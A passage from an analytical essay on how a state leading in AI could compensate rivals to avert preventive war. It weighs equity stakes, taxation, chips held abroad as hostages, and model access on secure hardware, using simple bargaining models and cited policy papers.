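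Voting rights can protect a shareholder's dividends, as they did in Intelsat. A rival with a large vote could oppose a sale of cheap new shares or a contract that favoured the majority shareholders. It would also learn more about the company's plans, which might reassure it. But a 20% shareholder cannot block an ordinary decision on its own. Its votes would also give the host state a reason to intervene, because few governments would let a military rival help run their most important company.

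A state can take away a shareholder's votes without taking the shares. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia. It also placed nearly all the shares held by Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, under outside management, so Wingtech lost control of the company while still owning it.

A rival would probably do better with ordinary dividends and a veto over a few decisions that affect its money, such as new share issues and dealings with related companies. Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on some changes that would harm its special rights. The US government might accept a narrow veto more readily than full voting rights. But the veto would restrain only the company, and the host state could still pass a tax without any shareholder's consent.

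### How to empty a stake without taking it

Suppose a successful AI company makes $1 trillion a year in profit and a rival owns 20% of the company. If the company pays out all its profits, the rival expects $200 billion a year. The table shows how each measure alone would affect this income, ignoring ordinary taxes except where noted.

| Measure | Who gains | What the rival receives each year |
|---|---|---|
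| American corporate tax at 21% | Home state | $158 billion |
| Corporate tax plus the standard 30% tax on dividends paid abroad | Home state | $111 billion |
| A special tax of 80% on AI profits | Home state | $40 billion |
| The company sells so much at cost to its own government that profits halve | Home state and its suppliers | $100 billion |
| The company doubles its share count and gives the new shares to a domestic fund | Citizens of the home state | $100 billion |
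| The company reinvests all its profits | Nobody at first | Nothing for now |

Some of these taxes already exist. The United States has a 30% tax on dividends paid to foreign investors. It exempts many foreign governments, and treaties lower the rate for other investors, but the United States could withdraw both concessions. Bostrom points out that most of the tax on a company's profits goes to the country where it is incorporated. This makes his model attractive to the United States, and gives other countries a reason to prefer an organisation like Intelsat, whose profits no single member taxes.

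Corporate tax alone would make his suggested limit of 20% too low for the rival in the earlier example. If the two sides had only the AI company's profits to divide, the rival would need about 18.3% of them. A 20% stake would give it 15.8% after corporate tax. To reach 18.3%, it would need a 23% stake, or 33% if it also paid the full tax on dividends.

Issuing new shares harms existing shareholders when the company sells them for less than they are worth. If it sells them at full value, each old shareholder owns a smaller part of a richer company and loses nothing. But if a company doubled its share count by selling new shares at a tenth of their value, each old share would lose 45% of its value. A right to buy new shares on the same terms would normally protect the rival, but CFIUS could forbid the rival to use it.

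The company can also move profits elsewhere, for example by licensing its best model to an affiliate for a small fee. The affiliate would then earn the money, and the rival's shares would pay little. Minority shareholders could sue, but they would have to prove that the price was unfair, and a new AI system has no obvious market price. Bostrom notes that the American government can already order companies to give its defence contracts priority, and in extreme cases can control prices. The government could therefore take much of an AI company's value as cheap services, without collecting any tax.

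Reinvestment is the hardest of these to object to, because growing companies often pay no dividends. The rival's shares would rise in value, but it would get no cash unless it could sell them. A freeze would prevent the sale, leaving the rival in the same position as Russia's central bank.

Competition could also leave the shares worth less than the power that AI creates. If several companies offered similar systems, most of the benefit would go to customers through lower prices. The leader's armed forces would be among those customers, and dividends would not reflect the military advantage they gained.

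Lawyers have some remedies for these problems. Oil and mining companies often negotiate stabilisation clauses, which protect them from later tax changes, and take disputes to arbitrators abroad. A rival could ask for the same terms, along with a minimum dividend and a guaranteed buyer for its shares at an agreed price. If the leader then stripped the shares of their value, foreign arbitrators could order it to pay compensation. To collect, the rival would need to find the leader's assets in a country willing to enforce the award, or already hold something valuable on its own territory.

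## Computing power and model access that the leader cannot take back

Shares in an AI company are worth only what the leader's government allows, and cash is worth little to a rival if the leader can later force the rival to return it. A leader could instead give its rivals computing power or access to its AI models, which might leave them strong enough to defend whatever else they receive. In the earlier example, the leader can keep the peace by sharing enough capability to lower its later chance of winning a war from 0.95 to 0.75. This works only if the rival keeps that capability, and AI companies mostly sell access to their models as a service that they can switch off.

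### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change it. Paying for a new electricity grid or allowing monitored use of an American model shares benefits. Giving another state the weights of a leading model, or a veto over the development of the next one, shares power. The line is blurry, because a very large payment that the giver cannot revoke also starts to look like power-sharing.

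Benefits might be enough to persuade an ally to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. Persuading China to stop developing very advanced AI would be much harder, because China could not count on the United States to keep its side of the deal. Justen thinks Washington may have to share power to get an agreement like that.

Most options on Justen's list are meant to preserve the American lead. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, or narrow models for a single purpose such as healthcare. It could filter the models' answers, monitor users and limit how fast the models run. These precautions make an offer safer for the leader but less useful to a rival that fears for its security.

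| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Main risk to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the leader's own chips | At any moment | Misuse that monitoring does not catch |
| A model on secured chips in the rival's territory | Only if it controls the chips' licences or updates | The rival breaks the security and copies the model |
| Chips that the rival owns outright | No, but it can refuse to sell replacements | The rival trains stronger models of its own |
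| The weights of a model | No | The rival removes the safeguards or passes the model on |

Such offers can also backfire. Justen warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to be paid more for stopping them. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons.

### Bargaining over power itself

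A rising state that fears a preventive attack could agree to rise less. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that divide a territory in each of two periods. In the usual version, a large enough shift in power leads to war. Chadefaux's version also lets the states divide the resources, such as weapons, that determine who would win. The rising state can then hand over enough of them in the first period to set both sides' strength in the second. The declining state does not need to trust a promise about the later division, because it will be strong enough to insist on its share. War never occurs in this version, however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been.

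States have sometimes bargained in this way. After the First World War the United States was building a navy that would have overtaken Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted limits and scrapped ships, some of them unfinished. In 1772 Austria, alarmed by Russia's victories over Turkey, received part of Poland as compensation, although the loss fell on Poland. Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than they look, because a state that expects trouble may quietly decide not to arm. That is plausible but hard to check, because such restraint leaves little evidence.

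The result assumes that states can trade military strength without trading anything else. A battleship adds little to living standards, but computing power can be used to design medicines or weapons. In a 1996 paper, Fearon studied states bargaining over things, such as territory, that also make their owner stronger. A state that receives a concession can then use its new strength to ask for more. According to Chadefaux, Fearon found that war still does not occur, because the state making the demands keeps each one small enough that the other would rather concede than fight.

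Chadefaux showed that this depends on both states valuing the future equally. If the rising state cares less about the future than its opponent does, it may refuse the large concession its opponent needs today, and the opponent may fight. A government that expects to lose office before the gains from AI arrive could be that impatient.

For such transfers to work, power also has to change smoothly. A state can give up tanks one at a time, but acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position all at once. If power shifts in a jump, the leader may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy the rival and one so large that the leader would then have to fear the rival. Sharing a model that made a crippling cyberattack possible could cause such a jump, and the leader could not share only part of that capability.

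Chadefaux also concludes that capabilities a state cannot hand over, such as knowledge and experience, matter less than they seem to, because they are of little use without material resources. That is partly true of AI, since even the best researchers need chips. But a leader that shared its chips and kept its researchers could still pull ahead.

A leader does best to share capability that becomes useful only as its own power arrives. In the example, sharing capability works because it lowers the leader's later chance of winning and leaves today's odds even. If sharing also lowers the leader's chance today to 0.45, an attack now is worth 4.5 to the rival instead of 4. The leader must then lower its later chance to about 0.71, and it ends up with 5.5 instead of 6. If today's chance falls to 0.4, the later chance must fall to about 0.66 and the leader keeps 5.

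### Chips as a hostage

A leader could also place some of its computing power where another country could take it away if the leader attacked. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy their independence, even if it became able to. One of their more speculative ideas is to house a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies would still use the chips remotely to train and run models, but the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

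In the example, once the leader had risen, it would gain 1.83 by breaking a promise large enough to keep the peace. If fighting also meant losing chips worth that much, it would have no reason to fight, and its threats would be less credible. The leader can go on using the chips as long as it keeps its promise, so it doesn't need to raise cash.

The chips that serve as a hostage must be worth more if the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. If AI made victory certain and war costless for the leader, the leader could break its word and gain the whole later share it had promised the rival, 3.33. The chips would then have to be worth that much, a third of everything the two sides have to divide.

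If the host returned the leader's assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait for that date and attack the next day. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while the leader uses them. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could instead return the assets a considerable time after the United States reached a stated level of AI capability. Its rivals could use the interval to negotiate or catch up. This would help them if the American lead were temporary, but if the lead kept growing, they would be weaker at the end of the interval than at the start.

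A deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive leader may be too large for its voters to accept. A sum that looks enormous now may also look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. If the leader puts half its chips abroad, then doubles its total stock every year and keeps all the new chips at home, the chips abroad will be about 6% of the total after three years.

Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy. But the leader would have to make the later deposits after it had become stronger, and it might then stop paying, as Iran stopped refilling its Security Account once it saw less reason to. Patell and Guest also mention assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but few governments that expected to dominate the world would hold back for the sake of these.

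An aggressive leader could try to steal the assets back by using the same weapons against the host as against the rival. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would have to notice the attack, and covert sabotage might go on for months before anyone could prove who was responsible.

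The host would also need the courage to punish the strongest state in the world on another country's behalf. Qatar was unwilling to release Iran's money against American wishes, even though the money already belonged to Iran. The rival would have a much stronger motive to act, but if the chips were in its territory, it could seize them even while the leader was keeping its word.

Destroying the chips would punish the leader without compensating the rival, and seizing them might not compensate the rival either. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that American export rules could require chips that wipe their memory or disable themselves if a foreign government seizes them. The threat of losing such chips could still deter the leader from breaking the agreement, but the seized chips would be useless as payment.

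Patell and Guest also consider taking the decision away from the host, with a mechanism that could automatically cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the United Nations resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic punishment does not depend on anyone having the courage to carry it out, but an enemy might fake the evidence that triggers it, and the leader could build new systems without the mechanism.

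### What a payment reveals about intentions

Patell and Guest argue that a generous payment would do very little to prove a leader's good intentions. They imagine a leader that is either restrained, and would gain nothing from subduing its rival, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. The rival cannot tell which it faces. The leader can pay a sunk cost, which is money it will not get back whatever it does later.

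Suppose a preventive war would do 2 units of damage to each side, and subduing the rival would be worth 5 units to an aggressive leader. A restrained leader would pay up to 2 units to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 7, because it would avoid the damage and later gain 5 by subduing the rival. Any payment too large for the aggressive leader is therefore also too large for the restrained one, so paying cannot show the rival that the leader is restrained.

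A deposit that the leader forfeits by attacking can change what the leader does, though it does not reveal the leader's intentions either. If the deposit is worth at least 5, even the aggressive leader does better by not attacking. If it is worth less, the aggressive leader makes the deposit, waits and then attacks.

Compensation, by contrast, can work even if the rival does not trust the leader. In the earlier example, the rival assumes that the leader will take all it can after the shift, and a payment of 2.65 still makes peace as good as war. Patell and Guest do not discuss compensation, but it fits easily into their model. Suppose the rival would lose 10 if it were subdued and 2 if it attacked first. With no payment, it keeps the peace if it puts the chance of being subdued at 20% or less. At 50%, its expected loss from peace is 5, so it needs a payment of 3.

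A less fearful rival also needs a smaller payment. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to subdue others. If the rival put the chance of each at 50%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, and the rival would need no payment. But intentions can change. New officials may be more aggressive than the ones who made the deal, and power may change the old ones, so the rival faces some risk even if the leader has good intentions today.

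Money can replace trust only up to a point. This calculation assumes that the rival keeps the payment even if the leader subdues it. If the leader would also take the money back, a rival that sees a 50% chance of being subdued needs 6 instead of 3, and one that sees an 80% chance needs 30 instead of 6.

### A claim that might not pay

In the example, a shortfall of 1.65 remains even if the leader hands over all of this year's pie. The leader could cover it with a claim on its later income, such as shares, an escrow deposit or the right to use computing power. If the rival thinks the claim will pay with probability q, the claim's face value has to be 1.65 ÷ q. The leader's later share is worth 7.65 today, so the leader cannot promise more than that. If q is below 1.65 ÷ 7.65, or about 0.22, no claim is large enough.

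| Chance that the claim pays | Face value needed | As a share of the leader's later income |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.65 | 22% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 29% |
| 50% | 3.30 | 43% |
| 25% | 6.60 | 86% |
| 20% | 8.25 | 108% |

If the rival judges the odds correctly, the leader pays 1.65 on average in every row it can afford, so a doubtful claim would cost it no more than a secure one. But q is fixed in the table, even though a leader has more reason to break a larger promise.

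Suppose that the leader would lose trade or forfeit assets if it defaulted on the claim, and that it pays only if this loss would exceed the claim's face value, F. The rival does not know the size of the loss and thinks any figure between zero and some maximum M is equally likely. The leader then pays with probability 1 − F/M, so the claim is worth F × (1 − F/M) to the rival. This value is greatest when F is half of M, where it equals a quarter of M.

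The best possible claim is worth at least 1.65 only if M is at least 6.6, which is 86% of everything the leader would have. If M is only 5, the best claim is a promise of 2.5, which is worth 1.25 and leaves the rival 0.4 short. The rival would value a promise of 4 even less, at 0.8.

Several smaller claims can be worth more to a rival than one large one. With M at 5, two separate claims of about 1.04 each would together be worth 1.65, provided that the leader faced a separate penalty for breaking each one. Chips in one country and shares held in another might meet this condition if the leader still needed both countries' goodwill. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could probably break every promise at once, in which case dividing the claim would not help the rival.

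### Models on the rival's own chips

The rival would have a more secure claim if the leader's AI ran on machines in the rival's own territory. Petrie and colleagues propose a technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor, and all data would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

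Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how a leader could preserve a balance of power by sharing a model with a rival. The leader would encrypt the model so that only particular devices belonging to the rival could decrypt it. The rival could then run the model without the leader seeing its queries, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader could not withdraw the model afterwards, so the rival would have a lasting capability rather than a promise.

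The rival's access is irrevocable only if the leader controls nothing the devices need to keep running. Yet Petrie and colleagues also want the devices to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, and to stop working if they miss one. Governments might require licences that expire, or checks that a chip is still in an approved place. If the leader issued the updates or licences, it could end the rival's access by withholding the next one.

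The two states could agree that a licence from any one of several governments was enough. They could also list uses that the devices would always allow, including running the shared model with its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues warn that a permanent permission is risky, because people may discover how dangerous a model is only after many have used it. The designers would also have no reliable way to fix mistakes in the permanent rules, but giving the leader the power to correct them would also let it go back on the deal.

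The rival would have to trust the hardware too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states could design it together. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Neither side could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to steal data. But either side might be able to shut the device down by making its processor give a different result, so the leader could still have an off switch.

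The leader would also take a large risk, because the rival might extract the model by breaking into a single device, and the leader could not undo that. One proposed safeguard is to test about one in every 1,000 finished devices thoroughly. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them, but the chance would be only 0.1% if the attacker needed just one. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, guards and background checks at the factories, and would distribute the devices at random so that no buyer could count on getting a particular one.

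Nobody could have offered this kind of access in 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but said that it could take several years to reach a very high standard of physical security, an estimate Patell and Guest still cited in February 2026. Nvidia's chips could already keep data encrypted during a computation, but not yet when several chips worked together, as large models require. Early versions of the devices might rely on locks, seals and cameras. If the leader gained its power before the technology was ready, it would have to choose between handing over the weights and offering access it could withdraw.

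### How long access keeps its value

Even access that the leader cannot withdraw may lose its value as the leader builds better models. Suppose a shared model lowers the leader's chance of winning to 0.75 starting next year, and newer models return it to 0.95 some years later. During those years the rival can expect at most the whole pie each year. Its total share also cannot exceed 3.5, because the leader could win 6.5 by fighting.

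If the model keeps its value for one year, the rival's later share is at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. Together with this year's pie, that is worth about 3.12 today, so the rival would still do better to attack.

| Years for which the shared model holds the leader's chance at 0.75 | Most the rival can expect from peace | Shortfall against the 4 it expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35 | 1.65 |
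| 1 | 3.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 or more | 4.15 | None |

The shared model therefore has to stay useful for three times as long as the leader's power takes to arrive. A leader whose models were improving quickly enough to alarm its rivals could make a shared model obsolete well before then. It could still close part of the gap in cash. If the model stayed useful for two years, the leader would have to pay only another 0.20.

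To keep the balance steady for longer, the leader would have to go on sharing new models. Aarne and Petrie consider having the devices block any new model until the leader had shared it with the agreed states. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to act like an escrow agent. More likely, sharing would be a political expectation, and the leader might charge a market price for the models. Rivals would then be relying on a promise again, and if they paid the full price, they would gain capability but no compensation.

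The rival would also need enough chips. With the same model and a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies. Aarne and Petrie note that even if the models started out equal, a state with more computing power could use its AI systems to speed up its own research and pull ahead. They therefore also discuss limits on each state's total computing power and systems that would let each bloc switch off much of the other's. Limits on data centres would not require the new hardware, because governments could track the supply of chips, but the leader would have to give up much more than a copy of its model.

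A leader would much prefer to promise that it will respect other states' sovereignty and not develop technology that threatens their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie explain that a rival might refuse because, by the time researchers discovered a threat the agreement had not foreseen, the rival would be far behind economically and technologically and would have lost most of its bargaining power. They suggest that the rival might instead use its remaining leverage early to insist on a balance of power.

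American policy has so far done more to keep control of American AI abroad than to give it up. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended export controls on chips and added controls on models. Data centres in a middle group of countries, which did not include China, could run the most advanced American models only if they kept the weights behind a narrow interface that even employees could not bypass. Those countries could have used the models without possessing them. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

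Petrie and colleagues expect export controls and companies' fear of theft to motivate much of the early spending on secure hardware development. The first buyers would therefore want chips that protect the leader's control over its models. A rival would need the same hardware without the leader's control, and would have to get the leader to agree to that while the rival still had bargaining power.
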